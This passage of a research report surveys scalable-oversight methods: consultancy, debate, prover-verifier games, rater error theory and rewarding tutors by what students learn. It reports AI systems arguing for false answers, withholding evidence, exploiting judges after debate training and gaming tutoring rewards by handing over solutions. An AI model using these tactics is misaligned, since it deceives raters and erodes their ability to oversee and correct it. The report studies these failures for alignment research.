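The translator also had two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. The sneaky translator had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could avoid it. The faithful translator resembles an assistant because it explains an answer it did not choose.

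When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for a false claim. Kim and Lee therefore call a verifier complete if it accepts the translator's correct answers, without requiring the translator to always be correct. They prove that the idealized game is in equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In equilibrium, the verifier accepts all the solver's correct answers and rejects all its wrong ones, so a translator that faithfully explains a wrong answer exposes the mistake.

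In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions had the right answer. A prover trained with their version of the 2024 method got 22.3% right. They acknowledge that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the loss. The models were small and the training lasted two rounds. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so they have shown that the tax is avoidable in one setting, but not that the translations help a human rater catch errors.

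### Consultants who argue for an assigned answer

Another way to obtain false claims is consultancy, in which an assistant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with questions about science-fiction stories. The consultant could read the story, but the rater saw only the consultant's arguments and quotations, with software marking the quotations it had matched to the text. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers.

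| Percentage of correct answers | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People did better with a consultant than alone, even though half the consultants argued for the wrong answer. Most of their mistakes came from failing to get the important quotations from a consultant who had reason to withhold them.

Khan and colleagues then made the consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one a model of the judge rated highest. The judge's accuracy fell, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more from the selection than those defending right ones, perhaps because earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, leaving more room to improve at arguing against it.

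Random assignment is therefore a good way to test an assistant but a dangerous way to reward one. If a consultant is rewarded whenever the rater agrees, its expected reward is the average of *T* and *F*. With the figures in the earlier table, that would be 0.875 for assertion and 0.525 for evidence, so training would favour assertion far more strongly than it does under the plain rater-accuracy reward.

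Letting consultants choose their own side is closer to how people use AI systems than assigning them one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, logic and images. When the consultant argued for the answer it thought correct, model judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In this report's terms, *T* and *F* were almost the same, so the judges' accuracy came almost entirely from the consultant's knowledge.

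Recchia and colleagues warn that assigned consultants may also hide a bias that matters in real use. Raters who know a consultant is wrong half the time have little reason to defer to it. Raters who believe a model is usually right might be much harder to protect. In their chat experiment, half the participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but brought no overall gain.

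### Letting the other side reply

In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the rater hears both sides of a question. If the true side only asserts its answer confidently, the false side can do the same, and the rater has no basis for choosing between them. A quotation or calculation that the other side can't explain away gives the rater a reason to choose. The true side therefore has an incentive to use evidence even if nobody retrains the rater.

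When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, consultants became more harmful. In debates, the same method helped debaters defend right answers more than wrong ones, and judges became more accurate. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. The verdicts they were at least 75% sure of covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

These results depended on quotations that raters could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, the debater on the false side could invent a different story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes COVID-19 experiments in which human judges saw equal numbers of true and false claims and had to rely on the arguments alone, without sources to consult.

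Debate helped judges less when they could see everything the debaters could. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges on every set of questions were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who was assigned a side. But on questions without a hidden text, judges who read a debate did only slightly better than judges who answered without help, or no better. When one debater chose its side, judges caught its wrong choices much more often than they caught a consultant's, but they also rejected a few more of its right ones.

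People with firm but mistaken beliefs can also benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

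| Percentage of correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, single consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |

People who read a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, but they still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. They also started with lower accuracy than the people with a consultant, so they had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. People may have learned which statement was right without correcting the belief behind their mistake.

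Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss fell just short of significance. Groups of model judges did no better. When copies of the same judge discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In more varied groups, they gave up wrong answers more often. Developers who use model judges to get cheap verdicts for training would be relying on the kind of judge that debate has helped least reliably.

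### Training the debaters

All those experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates in front of that judge. Training gives both sides a chance to find the judge's weaknesses, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

Kenton and colleagues, who also trained a critic to convince a judge of the truth, have the most encouraging result. In their main experiments, one model played both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The critic was therefore arguing for the truth when the solution was wrong and against it when the solution was right.

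Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training continued, while adding a critic kept its performance up for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the recorded answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without recorded answers can't tell when to stop training. The critic also made training slower and more complicated.

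This depended on the word limit, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions will usually lead debaters to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar project by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suggest the project's easier problems left little to learn about mathematics.

A solver's progress doesn't show that its arguments were honest. Kenton and colleagues found this when they weakened their judge and told both players to mislead it. The solver reached about the same peak accuracy as with honest instructions, even though training did not correct the critic and the judge's verdicts got worse. Letting the solver reply to the critic made a weakened judge more reliable, but both players still used tactics the researchers had hoped to discourage.

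It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On two of three sets of tasks, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques brought no detectable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Arcadia's main experiment covered only 28 questions, and selecting among existing outputs can't reveal tricks that a model would learn over thousands of training steps, so both findings may be right for their own settings.

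In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to debate questions about long texts, using a theoretically motivated form of debate in which a separate estimator evaluates competing provers. The rewards followed the theory closely, but the models either exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative arguments. They conclude that training may not find honest play even when it is provably an equilibrium.

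### When the false side argues badly

A low *F* may mean that the rater is hard to fool, or only that nobody tried hard enough. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a weak rival used confident assertion and got only 24% of false claims accepted, while the figure for evidence stayed at 20%. Assertion would then score 0.83 and evidence 0.825, even though a competent rival could have used assertion to get 85% of false claims accepted.

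Current models may well be weak rivals when defending false claims. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2024) both warn that honesty training may have handicapped whichever of their models was defending a falsehood. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep a consistent position because they expected truthful models to drift towards agreement. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) told their solver to give wrong answers, its output sometimes revealed that the errors were deliberate.

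Developers could train the rival, as Kirchner and colleagues did, but this produces a model that is good at deceiving raters, and they still can't know whether a stronger one would succeed. A 2025 study by Engels and others, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

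### When raters make mistakes in checking

The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but people misread tables and lose concentration. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to raters who make mistakes. In its example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it only after several checks in a row pass.

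Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the rater carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the rater does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose each correct check catches a false claim half the time, and the developers want to accept at most 5% of false claims. If the rater does every check correctly, they should require a claim to pass five checks in a row. If the rater does only 90% of checks correctly, a false claim could pass each check up to 55% of the time, so they should require six.

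The bigger problem is for true claims, because one botched check can lead to rejection. Even if the AI system answers every question well, the theory guarantees only that this rater will accept a true claim with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For a rater who does 98% of checks correctly, five passes are enough and the guarantee rises to about 90%. Adding checks improves soundness but reduces completeness, unless smaller checks are also easier to do correctly.

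Each application has to supply *q* and *c*, and *q* must hold for any strategy the AI system might use. For a schedule, drawing requirements at random from a complete list gives such a *q*, but many tasks have no complete list. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used models in place of people, so they don't show how reliably human raters would check.

### False reasons that help only the truth

Scoring both sides penalizes tactics that work for both true and false claims, but some misleading arguments work only for true claims and so escape this penalty. Suppose an assistant blames the leap-year program's failure for 1900 on the invented reversed test. The rater runs the program, sees it fail and rejects it. If the program had been correct, running it would have shown that the accusation was false.

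This false explanation could therefore have a high *T* and a low *F*, and score as well as the true one. A rival wouldn't expose it, because the rival can't make a correct program fail. An opponent in a debate could point out that the test isn't reversed, but it has to defend the program, which still fails.

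## Testing what the rater understands without the assistant

Developers could reward an assistant for how well a rater later answers new questions without the assistant's help. Raters can copy the assistant's verdict and reasons on the original question, so the new questions should be ones the assistant never saw. Researchers have developed this idea furthest with AI tutors, although they have trained those tutors on simulated students.

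### Three tests for one flawed proof

Suppose an assistant has helped a rater reject the earlier proof that *n* is divisible by 12 whenever *n*² is. A rater who understands why the proof is wrong knows that its middle step works for prime numbers but fails for many others. That rater should be able to handle a changed case, find a new error of the same kind and resist a wrong suggestion. Developers can test each of these abilities once the assistant is unavailable.

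| Ability | What the rater sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a changed case | The same proof with 7 in place of 12 | Sound, because 7 is prime |
| Finding a new error of the same kind | "8 divides (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1), so 8 divides *n* − 1 or *n* + 1" | Flawed: if *n* is 3, 8 divides 2 × 4 but neither factor |
| Resisting a wrong suggestion | The proof with 7, and a confident note that *n* = 14 is a counterexample | Sound: 14² is divisible by 7, but so is 14 |

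A rater who only remembers that "this proof is flawed" will wrongly reject the version with 7. A harder variant uses 6. Whenever *n*² is divisible by 6, *n* is too, so no counterexample exists. The proof still fails, because 6 can divide a product without dividing either factor, as with 2 × 3. A rater who has learned only to look for counterexamples will accept it.

Some of the notes in the third test should be right. Otherwise a rater could pass by ignoring all advice.

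Developers also need to know what the rater could do before seeing the assistant's message. They can test the rater at that point, or compare raters who saw the message with similar raters who did not. An assistant that says "flawed" and cites three invented professors will then get little reward, because citing them does not help the rater with the proof about 8.

These tests reward teaching, but they don't penalize manipulation that comes along with it. A message that explains the rule about primes and also cites the three professors would score as well as the explanation alone. Developers would still need a separate rule against false statements.

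### People who do better with help and no better afterwards

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who rated news as real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. This task is close to the work of an AI rater. In each session, participants judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misclassified and told it to persuade people of the right answer, so it closely resembled an assistant that knows the recorded verdict.

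The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. On new items people judged alone afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. This doesn't establish that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the larger drop, and the study had no group that practised without the chatbot. But three sessions of effective persuasion produced no sign of lasting skill. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same research group with 80 people, reported that accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% during the conversations and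 returned to 60% on new items.

Randomized comparisons give better evidence of harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already contained each solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. In their second, better-controlled fraction experiment, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and people who had worked alone solved 77%.

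How people used the sidebar seems to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so the hints may not have caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, which may have made it easier to give up.

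*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chat window did 48% better in practice, but once it was removed they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version with instructions meant to protect learning improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. A developer who looked only at the practice results would have counted both versions as successes.

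Help doesn't always reduce later performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had used it to write. People can also learn from complete solutions, as in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people learning mathematics. Those who saw worked solutions from ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help.

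An assistant that shows its answer may leave a rater more competent or less competent. The rater's accuracy with the assistant is about equally high in both cases, so developers have to test the rater without it to tell them apart.

### Scoring explanations after taking them away

Researchers who study explanations of AI models faced this problem before anyone trained language models as tutors. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. If people can still see the explanation when they make the prediction, it may just reveal the answer.

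In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a student model to imitate a teacher's decisions from examples, some of which came with explanations, then tested it on new examples without any. They measured the value of the explanations by how much they improved the student's accuracy on this test. The paper describes a trick that the test defeats, in which an explanation highlights the first word of a text whenever the answer is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. A student who can see the highlighting will always be right, but will learn nothing that helps with a text without it.

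In one test, the explanations were phrases that people had marked in film reviews as showing whether the reviewer liked the film. With 600 training examples, a student's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% when the training steered its attention toward those phrases. When the student instead had to predict the phrases as an extra task, its accuracy was 75.2%. Whether the explanations helped thus depended on how the student learned from them, so scoring an assistant by one student's progress could be misleading.

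*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) adapted the design for human participants, giving them one test example without an explanation after every two with one.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, left the explanations in place and corrected for answer leakage. An observer model tries to predict another model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results:

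LAS = ½(gain when leaking + gain when not leaking).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 35 points, while the other ten raise it by 5. The ordinary average gain is 32 points, but the adjusted score is 20. The adjustment keeps the 90 leaking explanations from dominating the score, but it still gives credit for leaks, and half the score now depends on ten examples. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may overwhelm the correction.

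Even good explanations often leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. They don't think leaking makes an explanation bad, and it doesn't make an assistant's message bad either. "This fails for *n* = 6" gives away the verdict and is also the best thing to tell the rater. A simple penalty for leakage would punish this message as much as a bare "flawed", whereas a later test would distinguish the two.

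### Rewarding a tutor for the student's success

A tutor whose reward depends on the student's answer is in almost the same position as an assistant with a rater-accuracy reward, and it has the same shortcut. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how strongly training favors that shortcut. Their tutor was a model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that stayed fixed throughout. The two discussed a mathematics problem, and then the student tried to solve it several times. The reward was

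*r* = (share of correct attempts) − λ × (1 if a judge model rejected the conversation, otherwise 0).

The judges rejected a conversation if the tutor gave the solution away or was unhelpful as a teacher. Suppose the student succeeds 95% of the time after being told the answer and 70% of the time after good hints. With λ = 0, the tutor does better by giving the answer, but once λ is above 0.25, it does better by giving hints.

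| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training the tutor on the student's success tripled how often it gave away solutions. This is the clearest experimental sign that rewarding a model for someone else's correct answer can encourage it to hand over the answer, at least with a simulated student.

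Tutors with a low penalty also got around the rule, some by breaking the solution into steps so small that the student only had to work out something like 2 + 3. The student attempted the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so its success didn't show that it could solve another one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning requires a delayed test on related problems, and that they had not tried their tutors on real students.

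Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more work into the student and the judge in *PEARL*. Their simulator lists the pieces of knowledge a problem requires, records which ones the student has mastered, and updates the record as the conversation goes on. It also gives each student a profile of traits such as attention and perseverance. Experts trying to tell the simulator's replies from those of real students were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

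A judge model scored each finished conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer, guiding with questions, adapting to the student and emotional support. Unfinished conversations earned no reward. Training raised the tutor's score for withholding the answer from 41.1 to 76.5 and its average across all eight qualities from 69.1 to 84.2, as measured by a separate model. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL's trained tutor in 64% of cases and the untrained one in 31%, but they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL's tutor in more than half of comparisons.

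*PEARL* uses an approval reward for teaching, based on how good the teaching looks to the judge. The judge agreed with experienced teachers on 82% of comparisons, but only 69% of the close ones. A tutor could learn to sound Socratic to the judge without its students learning more, and the project included no later test that would have exposed this.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words removed

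Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built the later test into the reward. (The title is an older name for the problem that too little help leaves students stuck and too much does their work for them.) They prepared 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems. The second problem in each pair has the same structure as the first but different numbers or a different story. One round of training runs like this:

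1. The student, again a fixed Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the second problem 16 times. Its success rate is *pre*.
2. The tutor and student discuss the first problem for up to 22 turns.
3. A program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder and keeps what the student wrote.
4. The student attempts the second problem 16 times with only those notes. Its success rate is *post*.

The tutor's reward is based on the normalized learning gain,

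(*post* − *pre*) / (1 − *pre*),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A student who goes from 12 to 14 also has a gain of 0.5, because there was less left to learn. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference. A discount for long messages and long reasoning reduces positive gains.

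A judge model also checks that everything the tutor states is correct, which includes not confirming a student's mistake, and that the tutor doesn't give away the solution, either outright or by leaving only trivial work. If a conversation fails either check, the tutor receives a fixed penalty, whatever the student learned.

Macina and colleagues expected that testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden would stop solutions from paying off. It did, but the tutor went on giving them away. They trained versions of a tutor with 4 billion parameters, each without one part of the method:

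| Version | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Testing on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The last column comes from a model that scores teaching quality, and that model played no part in the training. A version that left the tutor's words visible had too many unfinished conversations for a fair comparison.)

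The student gained about as much whether it worked out a solution or copied one into its own notes. Handing over the solution therefore didn't change the reward, so training didn't discourage it. This is the tie between equally rewarded methods described earlier. A test of later performance breaks the tie only if the student learns less from being told the solution, and this student apparently didn't. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

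Training a tutor of 27 billion parameters with the full method raised the learning gain from 0.22 to 0.29, and the tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training. The reward did not specify any teaching technique, but requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves. The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Independent work helps students over several problems, but each conversation covered only one. An assistant trained on single follow-up questions might likewise neglect anything that helps a rater only in the long run.

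### Less reward for success that needed help

The student can have an incentive too. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains the student model and leaves the teacher unchanged. The student first tries a science question alone. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake and the student tries again. A correct first answer earns a reward of 1, and a later correct answer earns only the average reward of all attempts in earlier rounds.

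If 6 of 10 students are right at first, the average reward is 0.6, so a student who succeeds after one comment earns 0.6. If 2 of the remaining 4 do so, the average over all 14 attempts falls to (6 + 1.2) / 14, or about 0.51, which is the reward for success after two comments.

With a strong teacher, the trained student averaged 76.2% on four science subjects. When assisted answers earned full reward, the average was 70.6%, lower than the 73.9% from ordinary training without a teacher. The student quickly got better at using the teacher's comments, but this did not help it answer alone. In most cases, it also did worse when the teacher knew the correct answer, probably because the comments then revealed too much.

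The same rule could apply to a model rater that learns alongside its assistant. Soubki and colleagues' small model, rewarded only for accuracy, learned to follow even wrong hints. If verdicts reached without the assistant earned a higher reward, the rater would have a reason to keep using its own judgement. Developers would have to set the reduction in reward for assisted verdicts carefully, because a rater that avoided help altogether would lose the benefit of an assistant that is usually right.

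### Adapting the tutor's rules to raters

No experiment so far seems to have trained an assistant on what a rater can do without its help. The closest measurement comes from Carro and colleagues, who asked a follow-up question after a debate and got inconclusive results.

The condition against false statements transfers easily. It would rule out the three professors and the invented bug about 2024 if the judge model classified them as false. The condition against revealing the solution is harder to apply, because the solution is a single word and almost any useful message implies it. A developer could ban only explicit verdicts, as in the evidence-only help that Jain and colleagues tested, and use the later test to check whether the rater learned anything from the rest of the message.

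It is also harder to tell which message taught a human rater something. A fixed model can take a test 16 times from the same starting point, because deleting the tutor's words from its input removes their effect. People remember what they read, so they can't start fresh with each message. Developers would have to assign messages to many raters at random and compare the groups, which would make each test result expensive.

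### Correct verdicts now or better raters later

Developers collect ratings to get correct verdicts, and a trained rater is at best a by-product. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, a lesson on prime numbers takes minutes and may not change the label. That is a good reason not to test raters on every item, but a weaker reason to skip testing altogether, because raters will later have to catch the assistant's mistakes on questions without recorded answers. The gains from practice in Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that competent raters are also useful immediately.

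Testing only a random sample of items would avoid most of the testing time. In the earlier example with an assistant that is right 98% of the time, asserting the verdict earned 0.952 and supplying checking material earned 0.880. Suppose raters working without the assistant later score 70% after assertions and 80% after checking material. If every item had a follow-up test, supplying checking material would earn more overall once the test counted more than 0.72 times as much as a verdict. If one item in ten had a test, each result would have to count more than 7.2 times as much. The average incentive is the same, but the reward depends on a few heavily weighted results, so training would need more rounds to average out the noise.

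The assistant must not be able to tell which items the rater will be tested on, or it could teach the rater on those and only assert its conclusions on the rest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a similar setup, where an auditor screens every answer and a judge reviews only some. If the auditor picks the answers for review, the judge's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy in general. Choosing the test items at random avoids this problem too. The paper also advises against recording unreviewed answers as verified, and the same caution should apply to a rater's untested verdicts.

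Withholding a known answer can reduce accuracy. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' study, a tutor that rarely gave away solutions raised the student's success by 21 points, compared with 36 for one that nearly always did. Rani and colleagues found a hint of the same trade-off in chatbot conversations. Guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fake news (0.46) but slightly worse detection during the conversation (−0.18). Both correlations were exploratory, and the second is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

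Developers can avoid much of the downside of withholding the assistant's answer by delaying it instead. The assistant could first help the rater without stating a verdict, then reveal its own after the rater commits to one. Developers would use the rater's first verdict to judge the help, and the rater's final verdict, given after seeing the assistant's, as the label. Raters who expect the answer in a moment may not try very hard, so this would work best if they earned more for a correct independent verdict, as in *SocraticPO*. Where a delay could hurt someone, as in an urgent medical decision, the assistant should give its answer immediately.

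### Coached raters and simulated students

An assistant rewarded for test results will teach to the test. For the proof about 12, it could tell the rater to reject any divisibility proof whose number isn't prime. With that rule, the rater would reach the right verdict for 12, 6, 7 and 8 without understanding why. The rule fails on the sound argument that if 12 divides *n*, then 12 divides *n*², so the test needs items like this, where the shortcut and the real principle give different verdicts. Developers can also write the items after the assistant has sent its message. Neither precaution is complete, because over a long enough training run the assistant will learn what kinds of item tend to appear. But coaching that works on a wide and changing range of items is hard to distinguish from teaching, and the rater still benefits from it afterwards.

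The evidence from simulated students is harder to rely on. A simulated student is a fixed language model that "learns" only from the text in front of it. It has no memory from one day to the next, doesn't get tired and isn't tempted to give up. In Macina and colleagues' tests, tutors that gave away the solution in 83–93% of conversations still produced learning gains of 0.13–0.14, about half the best tutor's. In Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who mainly asked for answers did worse than those who had no help. A reward based on the simulated student would miss this harm. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also notes that Pruthi and colleagues' results with human participants differed significantly from those with model students.

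Developers could train with simulated raters and use people to check the result. *PEARL*'s tutor scored 11 to 15 points higher than its untrained version with each of three simulators, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from exploiting one of them. But all three simulators were language models, and teachers who like a conversation can't tell how much a student would have learned from it. Developers would learn more by showing some human raters the trained assistant's messages and others the untrained assistant's, then testing both groups without the assistant a week later.

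Some questions may be too hard for any rater, however good the teaching. If a proof takes years of study to follow, no message will raise the rater's unaided score. The learning gain will be near zero for honest and manipulative messages alike, so the assistant will learn nothing from the reward. Developers can sometimes divide such a task into parts that raters can learn to check, and test raters on those parts. But a rater who can verify each calculation may still be unable to tell whether the calculations answer the question. The rater has to trust the assistant on that part, so it is useful to test whether the rater knows when to stop trusting it.
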